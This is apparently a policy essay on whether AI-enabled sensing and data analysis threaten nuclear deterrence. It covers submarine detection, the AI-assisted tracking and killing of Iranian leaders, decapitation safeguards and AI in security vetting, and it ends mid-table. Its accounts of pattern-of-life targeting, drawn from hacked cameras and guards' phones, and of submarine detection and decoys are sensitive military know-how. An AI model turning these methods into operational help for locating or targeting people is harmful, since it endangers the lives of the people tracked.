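*From Signals to Evidence* (2026), a two-part paper on using language models with sonar, distinguishes detection, which establishes that something is there, from recognition, which identifies it from faint tones and rhythms in its noise. Deep learning can help with both. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Underwater Acoustic Target Positioning and Tracking* (2025), deep learning can also locate sound sources with little prior knowledge of the surrounding water. Stefanick reports that the most successful systems combine neural networks with models of ocean physics, but that published systems still perform worse as the signal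 weakens relative to the noise. This seriously limits their use against missile submarines, which are among the quietest targets at sea.

A shortage of training data is another problem. In *Angle-distance decomposition based on deep learning for active sonar detection*, Zhang, Zhang and Yang (2025) describe underwater recordings as too scarce to train models well, and use simulation and transfer learning, which adapts a model trained on other data. A navy may have many recordings of merchant ships but few of a rival's newest missile submarine moving slowly at depth.

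AI can also combine reports from several sensors into a track, an estimate of where a target is and where it is going. But a few false alarms in a plausible order can look like a moving submarine. Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking software can fail even with unlimited computing power. Combining the sensors' raw data before deciding whether a target is present would catch weaker signals, but it requires sending far more data over slow underwater links.

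The third use is choosing where to search. Software could combine port departures, escort movements, past patrols and ocean conditions into a map of likely positions, and update it after each unsuccessful search. This could help more than better listening, judging by the random-search formula. But software cannot recover a signal that the sensors never recorded, and the method works only if the submarine's behavior is predictable.

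### Magnetic fields, wakes and drones

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance. Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, calculates that a detector ten times as sensitive would therefore have only slightly more than twice the range. The maker of one current detector claims a range of 1,200 meters, which a tenfold increase in sensitivity would extend to about 2.6 km. Some forecasts predict a range of 6 km for quantum sensors, which measure fields through their effects on atoms or electrons. That range would require 125 times the current detector's sensitivity. Coy adds that this detector is already a quantum device, and that natural magnetic noise limits the benefit of greater sensitivity.

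A moving submarine also leaves a wake, which can rise and disturb the surface enough for a radar satellite to detect it. In Chinese simulations cited by Stefanick, the chance of detection dropped sharply if the submarine was slow or deep or the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually both slow and deep. Lasers reach deeper into water than radar but can't penetrate thick cloud, which covers between half and nearly four-fifths of the Taiwan Strait, depending on the season.

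Underwater drones could carry sensors to many more places. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026) describes two Chinese designs, about 40 meters long and with a claimed range of 18,500 km, that were being tested in the South China Sea in fall 2025. Long range would help a drone search for a missile submarine, but following one is harder. A diesel engine gives a drone more range but is noisy, while a battery is quieter but runs down sooner. A single drone with passive sonar would have to outmaneuver the submarine to work out how far away it is, and a group of drones would have to exchange signals that the submarine might detect.

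Drones could instead follow a submarine in relays. Stefanick assumes, generously, that each drone could call the next from 10 km away, and calculates that covering 10 million square km would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. Cheaper manufacturing could make a fleet that large less impractical, but it wouldn't make the drones' signals harder to detect.

### Chinese research in 2025 and 2026

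China's "Transparent Ocean" program aims to connect seabed sensors, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, and to use AI to combine their data. Horowitz judges that the system is still being researched and prototyped. *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes* (2026), by the US Navy's intelligence director, describes a seabed network that China is building to watch submarines in places such as the South China Sea. Its gliders and buoys also measure temperature and salinity, which helps operators predict how sound will travel.

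Public claims about AI detection go beyond the evidence. National Security Journal reports that Meng Hao, an engineer at a Chinese helicopter institute, has worked on an AI system that would supposedly detect and track even the quietest submarines. Success in a simulation would be weak support for such a claim, because the researchers choose how the simulated submarine and ocean behave. The second part of *From Signals to Evidence* (October 2026) describes a system that detected simulated targets in simulated noise, and leaves tests on field recordings to future work.

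Researchers have tested some equipment outside the laboratory. Horowitz cites a report that a Chinese team tested a quantum magnetic sensor mounted on a drone in 2025. Chen (2026), in *China's test flight of a giant coil array*, describes a helicopter that towed large coils, which send out a magnetic pulse and measure the response of any metal below, but the study was about keeping the coils stable during geological surveys. The Star's *China tests powerful AI that could one day be used on submarines* (October 2026) reported an AI test during deep-sea trials in the Philippine Basin. Running AI at sea does not show that it can find a submarine that is trying to hide.

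None of this is a public demonstration that China can find a quiet missile submarine on patrol. A navy with that ability would have good reason to keep it secret, as the United States did during the Cold War.

### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

In the early 1950s the US Navy developed SOSUS, a network of seabed microphones. *Fixed Sonar Systems* (Howard, 2011) explains that it alerted other forces to Soviet submarines in transit. According to the Naval Submarine League, Soviet builders had mounted machinery directly on the hull, which produced steady tones that the network could track across an ocean. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, SOSUS detected Soviet submarines carrying nuclear torpedoes, and US forces trailed them closely.

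The Soviet Union's early missile submarines were also vulnerable because they took a long time to reach their patrol areas, as Rule (2013) notes in *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS*. *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015) says that when the Yankee class was the best the Soviet Union had, US submarines shadowed nearly every one that came within range of the United States. The US submarines could have sunk them before they fired their missiles. David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

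Long and Green, in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, use this history to argue that submarines and mobile missiles have been far more vulnerable than most analysts believe. Tracking most of a fleet in peacetime shows that the intelligence can be very good, but not that an attacker could sink every submarine before any launched its missiles. A review published by ISSF, an academic forum on security studies, therefore goes too far in taking Long and Green to mean that a lack of intelligence is no obstacle to a disarming first strike.

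The advantage also depended on conditions the Soviet Union could change. Its submarines had to stay noisy and in the open ocean, and their crews had to remain unaware of how often they were followed. Later Soviet submarines were much quieter, and missile submarines moved to protected waters near home. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a large acoustic advantage over Russia or China. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt with, 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985. Still, while the advantage lasted, the Soviet government was more confident in its submarines than the facts justified.

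### Narrow straits and open ocean

Geography determines how much of the ocean a rival has to search.

| Country | Likely patrol waters | Approximate area | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Atlantic and Pacific | Tens of millions of square km | Very quiet submarines and a huge search area |
| Russia | Barents, Kara and Okhotsk seas | 3 million square km | Nearby ships, aircraft, sensors and mines |
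| China | South China, East China and Yellow seas, and the Bohai Gulf | 3 million square km | Nearby ships, aircraft, sensors and mines |

US submarines can reach the open ocean directly, but Chinese submarines heading for the Pacific have to pass between islands, for example through the Miyako Strait, which is about 250 km wide. A Chinese study cited by Stefanick estimated that a US seabed array there could detect a slow submarine's steady tones at 30 to 63 km. At those ranges, two to five arrays could span the strait if they all worked and nobody jammed them. An array towed by a ship would detect the submarine at only 1 to 6 km.

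China can avoid the straits by keeping its submarines near home. Brookes says China's JL-3 missile can reach parts of the United States from inside the island chain, and that a planned successor will reach much more of the country. But Chinese military academics warn that US surveillance is likely to detect submarines as they leave port.

Protected waters, which naval planners call bastions, are smaller and easier to search, but the searcher is also in danger there. If the defender's sensors find intruders at three times the rate that an intruder finds missile submarines, the defender has a 75 percent chance of finding the intruder first. A missile submarine can also lead a suspected follower past hidden sensors. Russia is developing the Surrogat, an underwater drone that can imitate a submarine and has a stated range of about 1,400 km. Even a looped recording of a submarine can work as a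 decoy, because shallow water filters out some of the details that would expose it. AI could generate more convincing sounds, and the defender's permanent sensors near home could collect better training data than a visiting submarine could.

Britain's submarines can reach the Atlantic without passing through waters like these, but a rival that followed the patrol submarine out of port would not have to search the ocean for it. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* asks how countries that depend on submarines, such as Britain, would respond if rivals could consistently locate those submarines.

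### Will the oceans become transparent?

According to a forecast carried by Asia Times and repeated by Armed Forces Press (2025), sensors may reveal the oceans by the 2030s as radar revealed the skies in the last century. The National Security College's *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) warned that hiding missile submarines from new detection technologies might become impossible. Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, expects stealth to be "difficult to sustain" as sensors multiply, according to 19FortyFive.

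Stefanick, by contrast, predicts that missile submarines will remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reaches a similar conclusion after examining the main technologies separately. Sanchez found that only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and that the gains were incremental. In an earlier summary of the work, Sanchez explains that quantum sensors don't address the current technical limits, while lasers and satellites would need implausibly large advances.

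The case that missile submarines will survive is stronger because it covers the whole process from search to tracking, while many predictions of transparent oceans rest on a promising sensor without showing that the other steps would work. But Sanchez's judgment of AI relies on unclassified research, and AI is improving quickly. Stefanick's drone calculation would also change if drones could communicate quietly over long distances. Neither better AI nor better drone communication would remove the physical limits on detecting submarines by sound and magnetic fields.

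The Guardian's *Billion-dollar coffins?* (2025) suggests that rivals could closely watch contested sea lanes and coastal waters while submarines in remote deep water stay hard to find. This fits the geography better than a forecast that submarines will be exposed everywhere or equally safe everywhere. This surveillance would affect China sooner than the United States.

Stefanick argues that a surveillance system covering a whole ocean would be highly visible while a rival built it, which would give the owner of the missile submarines time to prepare jammers and decoys. A quiet attack submarine waiting outside a port for a missile submarine gives no such warning, and a government that finds no sign of one can't be sure that none is there.

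## Tracking leaders and command posts

An attacker who can't find every launcher and submarine could try to kill the leaders who would order a launch, or destroy the command posts that would send the order. There are far fewer of these leaders than weapons. In peacetime, most of them live in cities, keep appointments, and depend on drivers, guards and relatives who carry phones.

The best public evidence on how well such tracking works comes from Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. Israel killed at least 30 senior Iranian commanders in June 2025. On February 28, 2026, at the start of a joint war with the United States, it killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Much of what outsiders know about both campaigns comes from unnamed Israeli officials, who have reasons to make their intelligence services look formidable.

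### Building a pattern of life

Intelligence services build a person's pattern of life from small, recurring events around them. CTech's *Hacked Tehran traffic cameras fed Israeli intelligence before strike on Khamenei*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years before the strike. One camera near Khamenei's compound on Pasteur Street showed where bodyguards and drivers parked, when they arrived and whom they escorted. Algorithms used this information to build profiles of the guards that included their addresses, work schedules and the officials they protected.

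The guards were useful to Israel because the officials had become careful. Senior Iranians had stopped carrying phones, but *Targeting Iran's leaders, Israel found a weak link*, a New York Times report reprinted in Deccan Herald, describes guards who kept theirs and even posted on social media. Khamenei had ordered large contingents of bodyguards because he feared assassinations. Every extra guard gave Israel another person to follow, and an Israeli defense official called this "a weakness that we imposed on them."

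Payments and messages can provide information that cameras miss. A card payment, for instance, places the card's owner in a particular shop at a particular minute. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*, Israeli officials describe breaking into payment platforms and into the central hubs through which Iran had begun to route its internet traffic. Iran had built the hubs to be able to cut its citizens off from the internet, but the hubs also carried the messages of officials' guards, advisers and relatives.

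An attacker can find command posts in the same way, or steal a list of them. Israel's hackers got into databases of the buildings that Iranian security forces had set aside as crisis headquarters and fallback sites for leaders. An attacker with such a list can watch an emergency shelter and wait for officials to arrive, rather than having to follow them there.

Human sources supply what no camera records, such as what a meeting is about and whether it is still going ahead.

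### From records to a predicted location

Software first has to link related records, such as a license plate, a phone and a face at a gate that may all belong to one driver. It then searches for patterns, such as two guards who always arrive an hour before a certain minister. When part of that pattern recurs, the software can estimate where the minister is, or soon will be, even if no sensor has detected the minister.

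Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader spends 30 percent of Saturday mornings at a certain compound. A driver's car is outside on 80 percent of the mornings when the leader is there and on 10 percent of the mornings when he isn't. If a camera shows the car, the chance that the leader is inside rises from 30 to 77 percent. A second clue that is five times as likely when he is there as when he isn't, perhaps a guard's phone going silent, raises the chance to about 94 percent.

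The 94 percent figure is right only if the clues are independent. If the driver also owns the phone, the second clue adds little. If the guards are only preparing for a visit that evening, both clues mislead in the same way, and the estimate will be far too high. This is one reason to seek a different kind of evidence. According to CTech, a human source working for US intelligence confirmed before the strike on Khamenei that the meeting was going ahead, which gave the planners the certainty they required for such an important target.

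An Israeli source described the whole system to ABC15 as an AI-powered "target production machine." It turns images, intercepted communications and agents' reports into a 14-digit grid coordinate, which can be exact even if the targeted person is somewhere else. A team of people then validates the strike recommendations.

Speed matters too, because a prediction is useful only until the target moves. Rotem Abeles, a co-founder of Airis, says in The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026) that AI has cut the time it takes to search video and social media for particular behavior "from days to minutes." Abeles has a commercial interest in the claim, but it fits the pattern that AI helps most with processing.

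### The strikes of June 2025

Israel planned to locate 20 to 25 people and hit them all in its opening strike, because it assumed any survivors would be harder to find afterward. Deccan Herald reports that a "decapitation team" also reviewed 400 nuclear scientists and narrowed the list to 100. Iran says Israel killed 13 of them.

Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, died on June 13. A former Israeli officer told The Philadelphia Inquirer that missiles changed course in flight as Hajizadeh moved from an office to a nearby apartment. If so, Israel was able to track and hit a man who moved after the missiles were launched. Mobile launchers are protected by the same ability to move while a weapon is on its way. But The New York Times reported that Hajizadeh died in a bunker, which casts some doubt on the officer's account.

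According to Deccan Herald, Iran extended its phone ban to bodyguards after the first day's killings, and they were supposed to carry only walkie-talkies. On June 16 its Supreme National Security Council met in a bunker 100 feet under a mountain slope in western Tehran. The president, ministers and commanders came in separate cars without phones, but Israel found them because someone in their security details had broken the rule and brought a phone. Israeli jets dropped six bombs, aimed at the bunker's entrances and exits. The blasts killed guards outside, but everyone inside survived, and President Masoud Pezeshkian dug a way out through the debris.

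Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Iran's restrictions on guards' phones were a temporary setback, because a guard who can't use a phone at work will check it as soon as the shift ends.

### The killing of Khamenei

Israel's signals intelligence service, Unit 8200, had followed Khamenei for more than two decades. To Vima, reprinting a Wall Street Journal reconstruction, reports that he usually went to his bunkers at night, when Iran expected attacks, but was above ground on the morning of the strike. Asharq Al-Awsat's *‘Thought They’d Never Be Caught’* adds that the CIA had been tracking him for months. For much of the previous year, Israel had also monitored the almost weekly meetings of Khamenei and his closest advisers.

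The advisers had planned to meet on the evening of February 28 but moved it to the morning. Israel learned of the change and brought its attack forward. Jets took off at about 7:30 a.m. Iranian time, and their missiles hit the compound at about 9:40. The strike killed Khamenei, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, the head of the armed forces, the defense minister and at least a dozen other senior figures. Disabled cell towers around the compound kept warning calls from reaching the security staff, according to Al Majalla's *Israel's long penetration war pays off*.

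By the Israeli military's count, Israel had killed more than 250 other "senior Iranian officials" by the end of March. That figure depends on whom the military considers senior.

### How much of this was AI?

Israeli officials describe their new, classified AI platform as one of the most consequential advances in espionage of the past decade. Raz Zimmt, a former Israeli intelligence officer who now directs Iran research at a Tel Aviv institute, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI let Israel use data that it could always have collected but could never have processed. Analysts also used AI to sift a huge volume of intercepted calls, so in each case AI was used to analyze data that had been collected by other means.

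Unit 8200's hackers obtained much of this information, and agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, obtained more. Neither had to wait for the new platform. Israel had begun breaking into Iranian networks on a large scale about five years earlier, and its list of nuclear scientists drew on an archive the Mossad had stolen in 2018.

Iran's own mistakes also mattered. Its leaders gathered above ground in central Tehran after the largest US military buildup in the region in two decades, although they had tunnels and bunkers under the compound. A senior Israeli security official said nobody could explain why they did so.

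Iranian officials disagree about how Israel got its intelligence. Ahmad Vahidi, a Revolutionary Guards commander, said after the June war that most of it came from technology, while Mostafa Hashemi Taba, a former vice president, said that infiltration had reached the highest levels of decision-making. Both explanations can be self-serving. A security chief may find it easier to blame satellites than to admit that colleagues are spies, and an Israeli official who praises the software draws attention away from agents still in place.

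Nobody has published a comparison of what Israel could have done with and without the AI platform. The platform probably mattered least in the strike on Khamenei, since a good intelligence service can assign many analysts to a single leader, and Israel also had a human source. It probably mattered more in the longer campaign. A service would need far more analysts than it has, or software that does much of their work, to follow hundreds of officials at once, including some who had been in their jobs for only days.

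### What the campaign missed

On March 3, 2026, Israel bombed a building in Qom that belonged to the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader. Iran International's *Israel bombs council during vote count for Iran's next supreme leader* (2026) cites an Israeli official as saying the members were counting votes at the time. The strike destroyed the building, but the members were meeting online and were unharmed. An Israeli defense official later said the aim had been to stop the meeting, not to kill the members. Even by that standard the strike failed, because the Assembly chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba within days, according to the Associated Press's *Iran's Assembly of Experts picks 56-year-old Mojtaba Khamenei as next Supreme Leader* (Gambrell, Metz and colleagues, 2026).

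Mojtaba Khamenei was badly injured in the February 28 strike and survived partly because he had stepped into a garden. Ynet's *Hasn't used a phone, computer for over 150 days* (2026), which relays The Times of London, describes him as living in a bunker and afraid to come out in daylight because of US satellites. Israeli and US intelligence have had to rely on human sources to look for him, and some of their officers think he is dead. This suggests that software cannot find everyone from existing data, since it has not settled whether the leader of Iran is alive.

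Israel had a similar experience in Gaza. It spent heavily on the search for Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader, and even used software to look for his long stride in crowds. The Irish Times reports that soldiers killed him in October 2024 in a chance encounter. A drone filmed his last moments, but he was not recognized in the footage because he had covered his face.

The killings also failed to produce a more pliable government. The subordinates who replaced the dead were often more militant, and after a month of strikes senior Israeli officials described the government as battered but stable. In November 2026 Asharq Al-Awsat was still reporting attacks on tankers. In a nuclear-armed state, similar killings could pass the launch decision from a cautious leader to an angry deputy who has just seen that leader killed.

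### What carries over to a nuclear-armed state

Russia's reaction suggests that at least one nuclear-armed government takes the danger seriously. After Khamenei's death, its security services shut down parts of the camera system that protects President Vladimir Putin to isolate it from the internet. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin has heightened security and limited travel amid coup fears* (2026) describes a leaked European intelligence report alleging that Putin's close staff are barred from using internet-connected devices and that he has spent weeks at a time in bunkers. Some of these measures predate the Iran war, and the report also links them to fears of a coup. They show concern for Putin's life, but not necessarily doubt about whether Russia could retaliate.

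Ksenia Ermoshina, a researcher on surveillance and censorship, says in Modern Ghana's *Putin’s paranoia* that cameras are completely secure only offline, but are useless there because guards need live pictures of who is coming and going. She has also noticed that internet blackouts follow Putin when he travels between cities. Such a blackout may block a tracking device, but anyone who monitors internet outages can see roughly where the blackout is happening, so if one accompanies every trip, it becomes part of his pattern of life.

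Nuclear command posts use closed networks, which are harder to break into because outsiders can't reach them from the public internet. But Matt Brown, a security researcher interviewed in Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*, says that security inside private camera networks is often weak, because their designers assume that no intruder will get in. An intelligence service can buy the same model of camera and look for flaws in its own laboratory, or tamper with equipment before delivery. If it gets in, the network's owner may not notice.

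Bunkers protect leaders better than secrecy does, as the council's escape in June 2025 showed. They may also have protected Khamenei that month. Israel Katz, Israel's defense minister, said there had been no opportunity to strike because Khamenei had probably gone underground and out of contact. Other Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that planners had considered killing him before the June war but had agreed with Washington to give priority to the nuclear program. Both accounts may be true. A nuclear warhead could destroy a bunker that survives conventional bombs, but using one would start a nuclear war, which the attack was meant to prevent.

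A nuclear-armed leader faces a harder problem, because hiding interferes with command. Rami Igra, a former Mossad official, suggests that Mojtaba Khamenei, if alive, may send paper notes through several layers of couriers. A leader can govern a country slowly that way, but one who has ten minutes to respond to a missile warning needs a fast link to the warning centers and the forces. The staff and equipment for that link have to stay close by, and an opponent can watch the staff's routines.

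Killing one leader may not prevent retaliation. If five people could each lawfully order it, and an attacker had a 90 percent chance of killing each, independently, the chance of killing all five would be about 59 percent. The attacker may also be wrong about how many people have that authority. Israel had weeks to find anyone its first strike missed, because the survivors had no nuclear weapons. In a nuclear-armed state, one survivor with a working radio could be enough to order retaliation.

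Public boasting can make leaders feel more exposed than they are. At the G7 summit in June 2026, President Donald Trump said that satellite surveillance could read the name on a person's badge, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. A satellite 300 km up with a 2.4-meter mirror, the size of the Hubble telescope's, cannot distinguish details less than about 7 cm apart, so it could not read a badge. Engineers in Moscow or Beijing would know that, but their leaders might still wonder what else the Americans can see.

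### Delegation, Perimeter and letters of last resort

A government can try to make decapitation pointless by arranging for retaliation to happen without the leader. The simplest way is to delegate launch authority to subordinates in advance.

*North Korean Nuclear Command and Control* (Smith and Bernstein, 2022) describes the problems with giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, which it calls "pre-delegation." (It uses "delegation" for leaving the details to officers once the leader has decided on nuclear use.) Lower-ranking commanders may not know enough about the wider situation to make a good decision. A leader who waits too long to hand over authority may die first, while one who hands it over too early loses the ability to manage the crisis. Taking the authority back is also a problem, because it requires the same communications whose loss pre-delegation was meant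 to prepare for.

Russia's Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand," is a more elaborate solution. The Soviet Union put it into service in the mid-1980s, the American nuclear specialist Bruce Blair described it publicly in 1993, and the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still on duty. Public accounts rely heavily on former Soviet officers and differ on some details. In the usual description, the leadership switches the system on during a crisis. Sensors then monitor the country for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions, while the system checks whether it can still reach the high command. If it detects explosions and cannot reach the command, launch authority passes to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew can launch rockets that fly across the country and radio launch orders to the remaining missiles.

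Perimeter may make a leader more patient, because someone who fears that a warning is false can activate the system and wait, knowing that retaliation will follow if the attack is real. But the final decision then belongs to a few duty officers with very little information. They would know that there had been explosions and that headquarters was silent, but they might not know who had attacked, whether the attack was limited, or whether the leaders were alive but cut off. A fully automatic version would remove the officers' chance to hesitate, though most accounts say that Soviet planners kept people in the last step.

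Britain relies on its prime minister's letters of last resort. Each new prime minister handwrites the same instructions for all four missile submarines, which carry the letters in safes. If a captain concludes that an attack has destroyed the British state, and that both the prime minister and any designated deputy are dead, the captain opens the letter. The prime minister's options reportedly include ordering retaliation, ordering no retaliation, leaving the decision to the captain, and placing the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

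Britain's letters of last resort keep the choice of whether to retaliate with an elected leader, and an enemy can't cancel them by killing that leader. But the prime minister has to decide in advance, without knowing who the attacker is, what has happened or whether the war is already over. The submarine captain then has to judge whether silence from home means destruction or a failed radio link, and nobody can correct a mistake if the link stays down. Since no outsider knows what the letters say, neither rivals nor allies can be sure whether Britain would retaliate.

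### North Korea's law and constitution

North Korea has an unusually strong reason to fear decapitation because its command system depends so heavily on Kim Jong Un. Smith and Bernstein call him a single point of failure. If nobody else can order a launch, killing him could neutralize the whole arsenal.

In September 2022 North Korea passed a law ordering a nuclear strike if an enemy killed Kim Jong Un. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, quoted its wording, that a strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately." In May 2026 many news reports said that North Korea had just adopted this rule. The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* quoted the same words from a "revised" article of the country's nuclear law, and IBTimes UK's *North Korea Vows Immediate Nuclear Strike On Assassination Of Kim Jong Un* called the rule a constitutional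 "dead hand."

The constitution did change in 2026, but in a different way. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) prints the old and new articles side by side. Both articles refer to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the post Kim holds.

| Text | Who commands | What it provides for others |
|---|---|---|
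| Nuclear law, September 2022 | Kim alone decides on nuclear use | An automatic and immediate strike, under a plan made in advance, if a hostile attack endangers the command system |
| Constitution in 2023, Article 103 | The chairman commands all armed forces, with no separate mention of nuclear forces | Nothing |
| Constitution in 2026, Article 89 | The chairman commands all armed forces and, explicitly, the nuclear forces | The chairman may delegate authority to use nuclear forces to the state nuclear command organization |

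The 2026 revision therefore added an explicit statement that Kim commands the nuclear forces and an option for him to delegate that command. The article says he "may" delegate, which leaves the choice to him, although the Institute for the Study of War's commentary, which prints the article, says at one point that he "should". The article also sets no condition, so Kim could delegate before a war, during one or never.

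Analysts disagree about how much of this is new. The Institute for the Study of War calls it North Korea's first mention of delegation in connection with nuclear command. 38 North's *Quick Take* says the article probably just publicizes plans that have existed for years, and that the 2022 law already covered them. Both are partly right. The 2022 law already provided for retaliation if Kim lost control, but that retaliation would follow a fixed plan. Article 89 lets Kim give an organization authority of its own, which could include deciding whether and how to strike.

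Article 89 may be a response to Khamenei's death, but the dates alone don't show that. Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, called Iran "the wake-up call." According to the German broadcaster DW, North Korea introduced the updated constitution in March 2026, within weeks of the strike, though the text became public only in May. 38 North describes that text as a likely mixture of changes made at several sessions since 2021, so Article 89 could have been adopted before the strike.

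Smith and Bernstein suggested in 2022 that North Korea might be moving toward a mixed system. Front-line units would receive some authority over short-range weapons, while Kim kept personal control of the long-range ones through an order prepared in advance. The 2022 law and the 2026 constitution would allow such a system, but neither published provision divides authority by weapon type. Delegation would also require Kim to trust officers with a power that could threaten his rule, and he may never delegate.

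The older clause may be the more dangerous one. It applies when a hostile attack has put Kim's command system "in danger," even if he is alive and has ordered nothing, and someone has to judge when that has happened. A conventional strike on a headquarters could trigger it, as could a communications failure that officers mistake for an attack.

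## Hunting spies and losing sources

A government can avoid a long search for a rival's submarine by recruiting someone who knows where it is patrolling. Such a spy threatens the rival's belief that nobody has compromised its people, which is the hardest belief for it to check. Counterintelligence services use AI to look for spies in more records than investigators could read. Their opponents can search similar records to find intelligence officers and the informants they meet.

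### How investigators find a spy

A spy has to obtain secrets, pass them on and usually collect payment, and each step can leave evidence. Almost all of this evidence also has innocent explanations.

| Evidence | What might suggest spying | A common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Access records | Opening files unrelated to one's job | Covering for a colleague |
| Travel | Undeclared trips abroad | A family visit or an affair |
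| Money | Cash or repaid debts with no clear source | An inheritance |
| Communications | A second phone, or one that goes silent at odd times | A wish for privacy |
| Tips from defectors | A description that fits one employee | The defector is mistaken or lying |

Investigators make progress by combining these clues. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, paid $540,000 in cash for a house. He told colleagues the money came from his wife's family, and he passed two lie-detector tests while spying. Investigators then compared his bank records with his official contacts and found that he had made large deposits soon after lunches with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI arrested him in 1994.

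The same method can produce a convincing case against the wrong person. In the late 1990s the FBI suspected Brian Kelley, a CIA officer whose assignments and habits seemed to fit those of a spy it was looking for. Agents searched his home, and the CIA suspended him. The real spy was Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent. The FBI identified him only after it bought a file from a former Russian intelligence officer. The file included a recording of Hanssen's voice and a bag with his fingerprints.

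### Continuous vetting

The United States used to reinvestigate people with security clearances at fixed intervals. Ashley Jones, in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, cites 2017 guidance that set the intervals at six years for Top Secret clearances and ten for Secret ones. A spy recruited just after a check could work for years before the next one.

Continuous vetting has largely replaced these reinvestigations. It consists of ongoing automated checks of records on cleared staff, according to Czyz's *Personnel Vetting* (2026), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting* lists criminal, terrorism and financial databases among the records. When a check produces an alert, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency decides whether it is valid and worth investigating.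 The agency had enrolled about four million clearance holders by January 2025, according to Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says* (2025). It retired routine reinvestigations in June 2026.

The change also affects the people who build and maintain US nuclear weapons. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy, which is responsible for the warheads, has nearly 121,000 cleared employees enrolled in continuous vetting. The department now reinvestigates someone only if continuous vetting raises a question, according to the minutes of a government and industry committee (NISPPAC, 2026). An employee who never triggers an alert may therefore never face another full investigation.

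Much of this is ordinary record matching and needs no AI. The security agency is adding AI to speed up background checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who said the aim was for it to "make these little tiny decisions" and then refer them to a human. The Pentagon also plans to use AI to vet the Chinese connections of researchers it funds. Experts quoted in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) warn that software that misinterprets research partnerships could hide real espionage unless humans make the final judgment.

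Anomaly detection, a different technique, uses software to build a profile of each employee's normal behavior, such as working hours, files opened and amounts of data copied, and to give a high score to behavior that departs from it. The software may also compare people who do the same job. This could expose a clerk who suddenly downloads submarine schedules, but it is less likely to expose an officer who memorizes the schedules he reads every day for work. If he was already spying when the software built his profile, the profile includes his spying as normal behavior.

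Vetting files are also valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because they identify people with access to secrets and describe their debts and family troubles. In 2015 two cyber incidents at the US government's personnel office compromised data that included vetting files on over 22 million people, according to Czyz. A government that gathers more data to find spies has to protect all of it, or it will make recruiting easier for its rival.

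### What the published figures measure

US agencies publish how many alerts they receive, but not how many spies the alerts find or miss. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the end of 2025 put the rate at about 1.13 new actionable alerts per hundred enrollees each quarter, or about 1,130 in a workforce of 100,000. Most concern matters such as arrests or debts, so they aren't false accusations of spying. The council, which oversees the vetting reform, cites a Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency estimate that continuous vetting detects problem behavior three years earlier in high-risk jobs and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones.

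The volume of alerts has strained investigators. Czyz testified that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to over 100,000 in spring 2025. Jones, reading values off an official chart, found that they later fell to about 50,000. But the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* show pending follow-up investigations rising from 9,000 to 27,000 in spring 2026. The Department of Homeland Security, which counts its alerts separately, handled more than 500,000 in one quarter and rated 92 percent of them low risk and 2 percent, or about 10,000, high risk.

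The closest published figure to an error rate comes from a later stage, when the Pentagon seeks to deny or revoke a contractor's clearance. It must first give its reasons in a statement, which government lawyers review. Over a year, the lawyers reviewed 1,024 statements and rejected 90, or about 9 percent, as factually or legally inaccurate, according to NISPPAC. Human investigators had already handled these cases, so the figure is weak evidence of how accurate the original alerts were.

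Even routine statistics on continuous vetting are unreliable. GAO checked what seven agencies had reported in one quarter of 2024 and found that 86 percent of the data was inaccurate or incomplete. In its spring 2026 report, the Performance Accountability Council rated progress on managing personnel risk as "Poor," partly because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

### A thousand innocent suspects

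Because spies are rare, it is hard to accuse the right people, however good the software is. How much a positive result proves depends on the base rate, which here is the share of people screened who are spies.

Suppose 100,000 people have clearances and 10 of them are spies. A tool flags 90 percent of the spies and 1 percent of the innocent people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
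| Spies | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Innocent staff | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

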